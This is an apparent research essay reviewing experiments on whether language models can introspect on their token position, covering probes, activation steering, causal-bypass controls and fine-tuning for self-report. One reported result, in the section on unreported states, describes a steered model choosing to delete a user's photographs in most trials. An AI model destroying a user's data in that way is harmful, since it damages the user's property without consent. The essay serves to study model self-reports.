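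They tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they trained to make choices for fictional characters, such as picking a hotel for Prometheus. Each character had hidden weights on five attributes, and in a separate conversation the model had to state those weights. Early in training its choices were already good, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later the correlation rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state the weights.

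Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models, one with accurate reports and one without, and scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the measure isn't conclusive for a single model. An accurate model with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through an unrelated process.

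### What happens when the state is a token index

An outsider can count the tokens exactly with only the text and the model's own tokenizer. Another model's tokenizer could give a different count, because *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) explains that token counts depend on the tokenizer and the kind of text. Counting takes hardly any computation, whereas running an 8-billion-parameter model over 6,000 tokens takes roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations. Since the outsider can get the right answer every time with less computation, a correct answer from the model can't show privileged access, however the model arrived at it. The same answer could still pass the causal test if the activations that carry position helped to produce it.

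A user in a chat window has less information than this outsider. Anthropic counts the system prompt, the tool definitions and the model's own thinking toward the context window, and the user may see none of these. A model that outputs the full index therefore gives the user new information, but only because the model has access to more text.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, state the privileged-access condition in terms of mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The label the model has to report should share little information with the input text and a lot with the activations.

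If the label is an index drawn evenly from 1,024 positions, it has 10 bits of uncertainty, and the text removes all of them. The text determines an unmodified model's activations, so they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks. Taken literally, the condition therefore fails for every state of such a model. It becomes useful if the observer has limited methods, as when Singh and colleagues compared models with simple classifiers that saw only the input. The condition can also hold if an experimenter changes the activations, because the text then no longer determines them.

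Privileged access is also possible if the report is about the model's internal estimate of its position and not the true index. Suppose two chats both have 6,000 tokens, but a probe reads 5,200 from the activations in one and 6,700 in the other. If the model's answers are close to the probe's reading in each chat, they contain information that a token count doesn't. Wrong answers that match the probe are therefore better evidence of privileged access than correct answers.

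Something in the text could still cause the match. Short, simple words might lower both the internal estimate and a guess made without it. A control from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* would help. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models' answers to questions about language matched their own word probabilities better than those of nearly identical models, and found no such advantage among 21 models. For position, an experimenter could train the same model twice from different random starts and test whether each copy's answers follow the errors in its own activations more closely than the errors in the other copy's.

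The shared-computation test requires an ordinary use of the state to compare with the report. Short, explicit length targets provide one. If a model is asked for a ten-word sentence, writes it, and then outputs that the sentence has ten words, the countdown heads that Dunefsky and colleagues identified are an obvious place to look for a shared cause. Nobody has established a comparably precise use of the token index deep in a chat, so it's not clear what the report should share its computation with.

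Singh and colleagues require more than any of the three definitions. A model that labels a film review as positive also reads the label from its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They hold that introspection must be a second-order process, which takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. By this standard, "about 6,000" is an ordinary first-order answer, even if it comes straight from a position state. "About 6,000, but that could be off by 1,000" would be a better candidate if the model got the margin from how sharp the state was and not from general facts about language models.

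### An argument for grounded reports

The causal test is the one that an answer about position has a realistic chance of passing. The case that it does pass needs four premises:

1. The activations carry a position state at the token where the model forms its answer.
2. Later layers can read that state.
3. Training has linked the state to number words.
4. The answer runs through the state and not through visible cues.

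### A state at the right token

In the reply "We are about 6,000 tokens in", the model forms the number at the word "about", so the internal state has to be available there. The best evidence for this comes from short ranges, where probes accurately read the token counts in Moon and colleagues' summaries and the character counts in Gurnee and colleagues' lines. Both results come from models in ordinary use or their close relatives.

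Neither result extends to positions thousands of tokens into the context. The traces of absolute position that Ruscio and colleagues measured fade quickly, and no one has published a probe for the index at token 6,000 of a RoPE model. A failed probe wouldn't settle the question, because it might target the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with their early probes, and later realised that they had been probing for quantities the model didn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

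To check whether activations carry position when a model states a figure for it, researchers could fit a probe at the token just before the figure in long chats and test it on other chats. If chat lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 12,000 tokens, always answering 6,000 is off by 3,000 on average. A probe that was off by 1,000 would be too imprecise for exact counting but good enough to support an approximate figure. The probe should also beat a predictor that sees only the latest few hundred words, since text late in a chat may differ from text early in it.

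### Later layers that can read it

The evidence is strongest here. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's line-break predictions changed, so later layers must have used the count. Dong and colleagues' repair of positional vectors on long texts suggests that layers also use token position, though they may have needed only vectors like those seen in training, not the index itself.

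A state used for one purpose may not be available for another. A head that compares the count with the line width need not pass the count on to the parts of the network that produce answers. A state may also be computed too late to be reported. In the models that Atkinson and colleagues trained, the components that mattered most for reporting were around layer 38 of 64. In those with inaccurate reports, the components that mattered most for choosing were around layer 49, so the reporting layers could not use their output. Forcing a smaller model to store the preferences in its first 10 to 20 layers, out of 40, made its reports markedly more accurate.

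Position information appears early enough in the network for later layers to use it. Haviv and colleagues' probes could decode it within four layers, and the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku was decodable after the first. To test whether an answer can use this state, an experimenter could swap it at the answer token, one layer at a time, and record the layer at which the swap stops affecting the stated figure. If the swap has no effect at any layer, the state may still guide attention or line breaks, but the answer doesn't draw on it at that token.

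### A link to number words

Even a clear, usable count must be connected to the words that express it, and that connection can fail. In Venkatesh's *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 when given a list that repeats "apple" ten times. Yet a linear probe on the last token recovers the number of repeats with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on. Each "apple" is one token and the rest of the prompt is fixed, so the number of repeats rises in step with the last token's index, and the probe may be decoding position.

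Venkatesh attributes the failure to a feed-forward block in layer 14 that overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer. Some of the data suggest instead that, before layer 14, a probe could find the count but the model had not yet turned it into the right number word. When Venkatesh applied the model's final output step to activations just before that layer, the highest-scoring number was 12 for every list of 7 to 15 words tested. Removing the block's output never produced the right answer for lists of ten words, and for lists of twelve it changed the answer from 8 to 16.

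The link can exist, at least for short lists. Two larger Qwen2.5 models counted the ten words correctly, and Llama-3.2-3B did so when commas separated them. These results cover counts up to about 15. A figure like "6,000" is harder because it usually takes several tokens to write, so the model needs the state at more than one token to produce the leading digit and then the right number of digits.

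Ordinary human writing does little to teach a model to connect its activations to statements about position. People write that a letter has grown long or that they are halfway through a book, but they have no experience like the activation at token 6,000 and no words for it. This helps experimenters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training data contain demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate without examining anything. Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature partly because it has no direct human counterpart, and the same reasoning applies to position. A model that correctly reports "6,000 tokens" can't be copying how people describe their own position in a text.

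Because of the same gap, a model also gets little training in reporting token position. Next-token prediction teaches a network to turn an internal state into number words only if the training text contains those words in the right places. When a person writes about being tired, the text gives the model an example of a description matched to a situation, though not to one of the model's own states. There are hardly any such examples for token position. The closest are numbered lists and line numbers, which count items or lines rather than tokens.

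Models can also imitate text about language models, which is now common on the web and includes logs with token counts. In *Context Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to estimate the length of their own context, and on long inputs the estimates often fell on the same few values, such as 6.2K, 9.8K and 10.4K. The researchers conjecture that these values come from token-counting patterns in the training data. If so, models have learned what token counts typically look like, which does not help them measure the length of their own context.

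A sharp test that needs no further training would be to replace the position state for token 3,000 with the one for token 6,000 and check whether the probability in the model's report shifts from numbers near 3,000 to numbers near 6,000. If it doesn't, a few hundred training examples on short chats might link the state to the report, and the model's accuracy on longer chats would then help show whether they had. But the training might teach the model a shortcut that doesn't use the state.

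### An answer that runs through the state

There is almost no direct evidence for this premise about token counts. The closest is Gurnee and colleagues' "@@" illusion, in which answers about the lengths of two texts seemed to follow a disrupted character count. An answer that follows a disrupted count probably did not come from an independent reading of the text.

A model that ignored its position state would still give answers that rise with the true index, because long texts are full of cues to their length. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, by Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, describes a related problem with interventions. When researchers change an internal state and the report changes to match, they conclude that the report depends on the state, but the intervention may have changed the report by another path. Morris and Plunkett want an intervention that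 changes the state and couldn't plausibly produce an accurate report except through that state.

RoPE models allow an unusually clean test of whether a statement about position depends on an internal state, because an experimenter can add 1,000 to the position number of every token after BOS without changing the text. This change doesn't favour any particular number word, so if the model's answer rose by about 1,000, the answer would have to depend on a state that the position numbers affect. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model could still have a position state that comes from the causal mask and not from the distance to BOS.

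### Cases that divide the definitions

The table shows how the definitions apply to five models that all output a number for their position. The internal state in question is the position signal in the activations.

| How the model gets its answer | Causal link to the state? | Privileged access? | Shared computation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts sentences and multiplies | No | No | No |
| Copies a token-usage notice | No | No | No |
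| Follows a position direction when researchers steer it | Yes, if the steering doesn't act on number words directly | Yes, about the steered value | Only if ordinary behaviour uses the same direction |
| Learned from pairs of states and counts | Uncertain | No | Uncertain |
| Learned from pairs in which researchers altered the state | Yes | Yes, about the altered value | Not necessarily |

If a model counts 300 sentences and multiplies by 20, "300 sentences" could be a grounded report of an internal state, but "6,000 tokens" is an inference from the sentence count. The inference is easy to detect because the ratio of text to tokens varies so much between documents. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found between 2.4 and 5.5 bytes per token in different documents, with an almost constant ratio within each one. For two 6,000-token documents at the extremes of that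 range, a rule of thumb of 4 bytes per token gives 3,600 tokens for one and 8,250 for the other. Errors of that pattern would point to a calculation from visible length, since a state that counts tokens should give about the same figure for both. Testing documents with unusually long or short sentences would also reveal whether the model was multiplying a sentence count.

When a model copies the figure from a usage notice, the position signal in its activations plays no part in the answer. But someone could take the relevant internal state to be the number of tokens in the window. A causal chain then runs from that number through the software and the notice to the answer, so the copy passes Comșa and Shanahan's test, as their temperature example did. As in the thermometer case, the causal definition can't classify the copy until someone specifies which state the report is about.

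A false notice of the token count can show whether the model copied its answer. If the notice gives 60,000 in a chat of 6,000 tokens and the model also gives 60,000, it copied the number. Mixed cases are likely in practice, because the latest notice may be several thousand tokens old. The model then has to add an estimate of the tokens since that notice, which could come from a position state or from a guess.

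Steering is the most persuasive evidence for a causal link, but it might change a model's answer without acting through the internal state the answer describes. If researchers add the difference between the positional vectors for tokens 9,000 and 6,000, and the answer rises from 6,000 to 9,000, no visible cue explains the shift because the text hasn't changed. But the added vector might directly raise the scores of large numbers, just as a push on the last layer can favour concluding words whatever the text contains. A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post compares this to a playwright who has a bet on working the word "aardvark" into a scene and might have a character claim to see one, even though the playwright doesn't see one.

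As a control, the steered model should still answer unrelated questions correctly, such as that a leap year has 366 days and a chessboard has 64 squares. A vector for 7,500 should also produce answers near 7,500, not just larger ones. If researchers ask whether the chat is longer than 8,000 tokens, and then whether it is shorter, the answers should flip between yes and no, which a general push toward large numbers wouldn't explain. Merzouk and colleagues changed how long replies ran by steering their remaining-length direction, but they didn't ask the model for an estimate, so their result is about behaviour rather than reports.

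If steering the model's activations makes it answer 9,000 when the chat still has 6,000 tokens, the answer is wrong about the chat and accurate only as a description of the altered state. Accuracy about the text and dependence on the state usually occur together, and the experiment separates them by changing the state but not the text.

Training a model on pairs of activations and counts does not guarantee that its reports will depend on the activations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a closely related case, in which models were fine-tuned to report the activation of a single neuron at a chosen token. On new texts, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran. For some neurons in early layers, the reports followed the new value,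 with a correlation as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, at tokens well before the question, the reports did no better than chance. The models had learned to predict the neuron's value from the surrounding text, much as someone without access to the activations might.

A model trained to report its position would be more likely to infer the answer from the text than one trained to report a neuron's value, because the text completely determines the token count, while a neuron's value is hard to guess from the text. The model could learn to answer perfectly in training without using the internal state that researchers had paired with the count.

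Tang and colleagues' remedy is to overwrite the state during training as well, and to reward the model for reporting the new value:

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on overwritten values) + β × (change in ordinary predictions).

The last term keeps the model from drifting from its normal behaviour. With this loss, reports followed overwritten values far better and became slightly more accurate on natural ones, especially on text unlike the training data. The equivalent for position would replace the state at token 6,000 with the state at a randomly chosen token and require the model to output the randomly chosen token's index.

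Fine-tuning a model to report its position state would make its reports depend on that state, but it wouldn't show that existing models have the ability. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their study because fine-tuning may install a new mechanism just for the task. Tang and colleagues found signs of this. When they switched their trained add-on off while the model read the text, and on only for the question, the reports stopped following overwritten values, even for early layers. Training had to change the network where the signal arose, so the state the model reported was partly a product of the training. For neurons, the report also came from a small regression attached to the last layer, not from number words, and Tang and colleagues concede that some would call the result just a probe.

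They also trained models on texts of 16 to 128 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 512. As the texts got longer, the reports' accuracy fell more for overwritten values than for natural ones. A model trained this way on short chats could therefore still give plausible answers at token 6,000 that no longer depended on the state.

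## Experiments that compare internal states with self-reports

To test directly whether a model's statement about its position is grounded, researchers would ask the model for its token count, probe its activations on the same run, and then change the internal state that represents position to see whether the stated number changes. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, either for the token index or for the number of tokens used. Some researchers have asked models for token counts without looking at activations. Others have compared activations with answers, but for other states, such as emotions, planted disturbances and the length of a reply that the model hasn't written yet. These studies still bear on the four premises of the argument for grounded reports: the state is present at the right token, later layers can read it, it is linked to number words, and the answer is computed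 from it.

### Asking models for a token count

*Context Language Models* compared three models' estimates of context length with the true lengths on the same 50 inputs. Estimates in the paper kept falling on a few values, such as 6.2K. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. The paper then repeated the test with a hint that gave the token count 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the input. The hints improved the estimates, and later hints helped more.

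A reader with no internal count would show the same pattern. Someone who judges the length of a text by eye and is typically off by 40% would be off by 4,000 tokens on a 10,000-token text. A hint at the 25% mark would leave 7,500 tokens to judge and cut the error to 3,000, and a hint at the 75% mark would cut it to 1,000. So the benefit of hints is not evidence that an answer depends on a position state.

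Models also misjudge the length of what they have just written. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models Tower of Hanoi puzzles, some of which take thousands of moves to solve, and then asked each model how many tokens its solution had taken. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reply mentioned worries about running out of tokens, and about 19% too low otherwise. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up on puzzles because they overestimate how many tokens they need. But the models gave their estimates after replying, so the experiment can't show whether overestimating led them to give up or the reverse. Reading their own remarks about running out of room could also have prompted the models to give larger numbers.

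Researchers also have to ask for the self-report while the text is still in the context. Reasoning models write long passages before they answer, and some services delete these passages before the next turn. *Context Language Models* gives the default chat format of Qwen3.6-27B as an example. After the deletion, the activations hold no count of the missing tokens, just as when a chat's oldest messages have been removed.

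The unit of counting also matters. One task in *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of token-level skills, asks how many English words a quoted sentence contains, but the answer key gives the number of tokens, which ranges from 5 to 254. If some words take several tokens, a model that counted the words correctly would lose marks.

A model's activations don't depend on how fast the hardware runs, so they contain no record of elapsed seconds. Questions about time therefore show how models answer when they have no relevant internal state to draw on. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, had four models complete 68 tasks and then asked how many seconds each reply had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B's average estimate was close, at 30 seconds against a true 27, but its estimates had no correlation with the actual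 durations across tasks. A model can get the average nearly right by giving a stock answer that happens to suit the test, and the same could happen with token counts if all the test chats had similar lengths.

These results are also limited evidence about token counts. On the same hardware, a longer reply usually takes longer to generate, so a model that could read its own token count could at least rank its replies by duration. Garikaparthi asked models which of two tasks had taken longer after they completed both, and they did no better than when they had guessed beforehand. However, the pairs were deliberately hard, and some durations differed by less than 5%.

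### A stated length and a probe

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Dong and colleagues who studied positional vectors) comes closest to a direct test. It compared a model's stated estimate of the length of its coming reply with what a probe could find. Such estimates have a practical use. Merzouk and colleagues mention an earlier system that asked a model for its expected response length and scheduled its work accordingly.

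They trained a nonlinear probe on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict how many tokens the model would write. They also told chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it. They instead gave base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, a few worked examples with the correct lengths. The researchers scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the replies in exactly the right order of length. The base models' estimates had a correlation near zero, most chat models' estimates were only slightly better, and the probe did much better than either.

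Rank correlation ignores mistakes of scale, so confusing words with tokens would barely lower a model's score. The gap between internal states and self-reports must therefore have another cause. Dong, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their coming response than they can state. This would mean that the state exists but isn't linked to number words.

Their comparison gives the probe an advantage, however. It learned from many prompts paired with their true lengths, while the chat models had no examples. The probe could have learned which kinds of question get long answers, which a predictor could also learn from the text alone. The two methods also used different activations, because asking for an estimate changes the prompt. The researchers scored the estimate against a reply that the model had written in a separate run without that request, so a model could accurately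 forecast the reply it was about to write and still get a poor score. The task is also to forecast a reply's length, so even a perfect result wouldn't show whether a model can state how many tokens have already passed.

### Ratings that follow an internal direction

Work on emotions gives stronger evidence that a model's numeric self-reports can track an internal state. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) generated 40 ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and Llama-3.2-3B. After every turn, they asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so no rating could influence a later one.

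They compared the ratings with a probe score, which measures how far the activations in the latest reply lie along a direction that separates, for example, happy text from sad text. They computed this score before adding the question to the conversation.

At first the ratings seemed almost useless, because the model's most probable digit was nearly always one of a few values. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits:

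expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9).

Suppose the model gives the digits 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after one turn, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 after the next. The most probable digit is 6 both times, but the expected rating rises from 6.1 to 6.3.

The expected ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe scores, depending on the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe score accounted for about 93% of the variation in the ratings for the best concept. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along a concept's direction, the rating moved the same way. So for these states, the internal direction seems to be linked to number words, and the rating depends on that direction.

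There are two reasons for caution. An outsider who read the conversation could probably also guess the model's rating. And steering toward happiness might make a model rate anything more highly. Ruling out this second possibility would require having the steered model rate something other than itself.

The digit probabilities could shift with the true length even when the model's estimates always land on 6.2K or 9.8K and so seem like stock answers. A better way to ask about position would be to use chats of under 10,000 tokens, ask how many thousand tokens each chat contains as a single digit from 0 to 9, and compute the expected digit from the probabilities. If the expected digit followed a probe's reading more closely than it followed the visible length of the text, that would be the first real evidence of a grounded report about position.

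### Reporting where a disturbance is

Several groups have tested whether a model can locate a change in its own activations. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with ten labelled tokens. The researchers either add a concept vector to the activation at one of these tokens or leave all ten unchanged, and the text is the same either way. A concept vector can be, for example, the difference between the activation for one topic and the average for many words. The model has to answer with the label of the altered token or with "none". Random guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

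| Model | Correct label, labels in order | Correct label, labels shuffled | "None" on unaltered prompts, in order | "None" on unaltered prompts, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 50.4% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 31.0% | 86.7% | 38.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.9% | 53.0% | 96.7% | 78.9% |

Each figure is an average over three kinds of label (digits, letters and number words). With shuffled labels, Llama named an altered token in 61% of the prompts where nothing had changed, so its correct answers in that condition are weaker evidence than they seem. The experiment also used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would presumably be lower. Random directions of the same size didn't work, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough.

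Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible and found two groups. The first group, which they call gate heads, consists of 32 heads in the middle layers of each model and affects whether the model reports a change at all. The second group, the router heads, consists of one or two heads in a single later layer and helps select which label the model gives. The router heads attend from the end of the prompt to the token just after the altered one.

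The researchers tested this by swapping head outputs between runs. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with one altered token and the router heads' outputs came from a run with a different altered token, the model usually reported the location from the router heads' run. When the gate heads' outputs came from an unaltered run, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads' outputs still carried the location. Forcing the router heads to attend to a different position changed the answer to that position, although less reliably in Gemma.

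In this task, the model reports the location of a disturbance, not a token's index. A head that attends to the disturbed spot can help pick out the matching label from the prompt without any information about whether the spot is token 40 or token 4,000. Ordinary text has no such disturbance for a head to attend to. Still, the result supports two of the premises in a similar case, because researchers can trace and interrupt the path by which a change in the activations leads to the right word. The same head-swapping method would also work on a model's answer about its token index, using two chats of different lengths.

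### A probe and an answer on the same trials

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a similar task and added a linear probe, so the model's self-reports can be compared with the information about position in its activations. Their prompt has nine numbered sentences, and they add a vector to every token of one of them. The model answers with a number from 1 to 9, so chance is 11.1%. On the same trials, the probe predicts the altered sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

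They ran the test on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the answers 89.6%. Nobody had trained the model to do the task, so ordinary next-token prediction must have taught it to connect the state with a number word. This is mildly encouraging for self-reports of position, because it shows that such links can arise without examples of anyone describing the state.

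The gap at the early stage is harder to interpret. A model that has seen so little text may be unable to answer even an easy question, such as which sentence mentions a dog. If it can't, its failure to report the altered sentence is little evidence about its access to internal states. The later results also depend on where the vector is added. The researchers chose layer 0 because it gave the best answers. When they added the vector at layer 6 instead, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

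Rubin and colleagues also ran the probe on the same network before any training, and it found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a separate experiment on untrained networks, with no question in the prompt, a probe applied 256 tokens after the end of the list still identified the location of the disturbance 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% without a disturbance. Chi and colleagues' probe could also decode the position index from an untrained network. In both cases the architecture supplies the information, but how a model comes to use it in an answer still needs explaining.

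### A state that models don't report

The clearest negative result is about pain. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that other researchers had found in open models by comparing descriptions of pain with matched descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they responded to neutral tasks, then asked them in a new turn whether anything had changed. The models had five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing.

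Steering can change the text of a model's answer, so the model could detect the steering by reading its own strange words. Ferrara therefore asked every question again with the same text but no steering. Only the difference between the two reports could come from the internal state.

There was almost no difference between the steered models and the text-only versions. In the two smaller models, Ferrara tested pain, sadness and fear at four strengths, with three wordings of the question. In 106 of the 108 combinations, the steered model never named the right emotion in a trial where the text-only version failed to. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials.

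A linear probe on the last token before the report could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. The model's answers didn't mention the state, even though the activations carried it at the point of the report and later layers could use it.

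"Pain" may not be the right name for the direction. When Ferrara steered the models and had them complete "I feel:", the completions contained words like "guilty" and "worthless" but no words for physical pain. A model might have a state that it would describe in other terms. But an unsuitable label wouldn't explain why most of the reports described no change at all.

Training might also suppress reports of feelings, since companies often train chat models to deny having them. Ferrara tested this with an adapter (a small set of added weights) that removes the denial, and the models still didn't name the state. Training might not suppress reports of position, because companies have no obvious reason to train a model to deny how long its context is.

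Ferrara also ran the control needed to interpret the emotion ratings, which was to have steered models judge the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. With steering on throughout the question and answer, strongly steered models sometimes named pain when asked about themselves, but they named it about as often when judging the passage. The largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. For sadness and fear, the difference was larger in 6 of 20 cases, between 2 and 30 points. Some of the shift in a steered report may therefore come from a general change in the tone of the model's writing, though this may not explain all of it. For position, the matching control would be to steer the model toward a later token position and ask for the length of a different document.

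### Answers that the input can explain

A model may report its internal state correctly without drawing on that state. Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment with this possibility in mind. In the first, earlier researchers had computed a score from a model's activations on each of many sentences and used it to give the sentence one of two labels. They then showed the model a series of labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one. To succeed, the model seemed to need some sense of its own activations.

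The sentences described everyday actions, some unethical, and the scores came partly from a probe for whether an action was unethical. A model could therefore learn the labels by judging the actions. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that its direction had no particular meaning. The accuracy of two Llama models then fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

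I would expect that result even from a model with some real access, because training gives it no reason to read off a meaningless direction. So this control is better evidence that the original success had an ordinary explanation than that models have no access at all.

In a second, simpler comparison, Singh and colleagues used another group's labels, which recorded how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. They trained a classifier to predict these labels from the bare token vectors of the names involved. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier's accuracy was 57% and 50% on the two tasks, and the model's own accuracy was 48% and 42%. The comparison favours the classifier, which had 450 training examples while the model had 30, but it still shows that information in the input was enough to predict the labels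 this accurately.

This objection is much stronger for token position, because an outsider with the tokenizer can always determine the position at least as accurately as the model. The only useful evidence is therefore whether errors in the model's reports match errors in its internal state, and whether the reports change when that state is altered.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model detects that someone has planted a concept in its activations. They added a third condition, in which a prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic, without planting anything in its activations. Llama-3.1-70B had seemed good at detecting planted concepts, but in this condition it also reported that its activations had been tampered with. When the researchers let it choose between "changed text", "changed activations" and "no change", its accuracy was near chance. Gemma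 3 27B couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart either. The researchers suggest that models notice something odd without noticing where it comes from.

Whether the disturbance experiments show introspection depends on how it is defined. Zou and colleagues kept the text the same in every run, so the anomaly could only be internal. They argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. Singh and colleagues would require a separate process that represents the one being reported. This disagreement matters less for position, because a model that outputs a token count has no anomaly to detect. Experiments on position would still need a condition in which the text is misleading, such as a 1,000-token chat full of remarks about how long it has become.

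### What training adds

Training might teach models to report a state that they don't report by default, but the trained model could either read the state or make a new estimate from the text. Ferrara's design distinguishes these possibilities for the pain direction. The two smaller models learned to report the condition from 80 tasks. The text of each conversation was fixed to the unsteered version, so only the activations differed between conditions. On 40 tasks that the models hadn't trained on, their reports were correct every time.

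So the training did create a reading of the state, because there was nothing else to read. It also supplied the link between the state and words, which had been missing, but that link didn't generalize well. When Ferrara trained a reporter on some states and tested it on others, it often answered "nothing" for the new ones, and otherwise mostly used the name of a similar state from training. Training seems to have taught the reporter to translate particular directions into particular words, rather than uncovering a general ability.

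A model can normally work out its position from the text. In LARFT, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, a model writes a response, and the software then adds the question "Count how many words are in the text above?" after it. The training target is the true number of words, and the model gets the same reward for a correct number whether it adds up the words in each sentence, guesses from the number of paragraphs, or uses some other method.

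Zhang and colleagues found that a probe could predict response length better from the model's activations after training. This may mean that the model's internal count had improved. But the method also trains models to hit a requested length, and the more closely a model follows the request, the better the request predicts the final length. A probe that picked up the request would improve without any change in counting, at least in the deeper layers, where the activations at the first token of the response already contained some information about the length.

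A side experiment suggests that counting and controlling length are fairly separate skills. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only to count words, then measured how well they kept to a requested length. Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. Models trained on counting and then on length control scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained only on length control. So learning to count had little effect on length control by itself, though it seems to have made later training more effective. By Atkinson and colleagues' standard, a grounded report should share its computation with the behaviour it describes, and the small changes after counting-only training give little sign of that.

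Progress statements are a harder case because the correct answer depends on how much the model goes on to write, which isn't in the text yet. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues probed reasoning models for the fraction of their reasoning completed, and also trained models to state that fraction in words. A trained model could draw on an internal forecast, divide the number of tokens so far by a typical length, or judge from the text how much of the problem remains. The probes did only modestly better than the simple division, so accuracy alone could provide little evidence that a model uses a forecast.

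An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a second model on the same partial solutions and labels to predict the first model's progress. If the second model does just as well, the trained statements don't need access to the first model's state. If it does worse, the first model may have an advantage, though the second might be a weaker judge of the subject. Using a copy of the first model trained from a different random start would make the comparison fairer.

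The stricter approach is to hold the text fixed and change only the state, as Ferrara did for pain. In a RoPE model, researchers could shift the position numbers by varying amounts and set the training labels to match the shifted numbers instead of the true token count. If the model learned those labels, tests on lengths outside the training range would show whether it had learned to read position in general or only the particular values it had seen.
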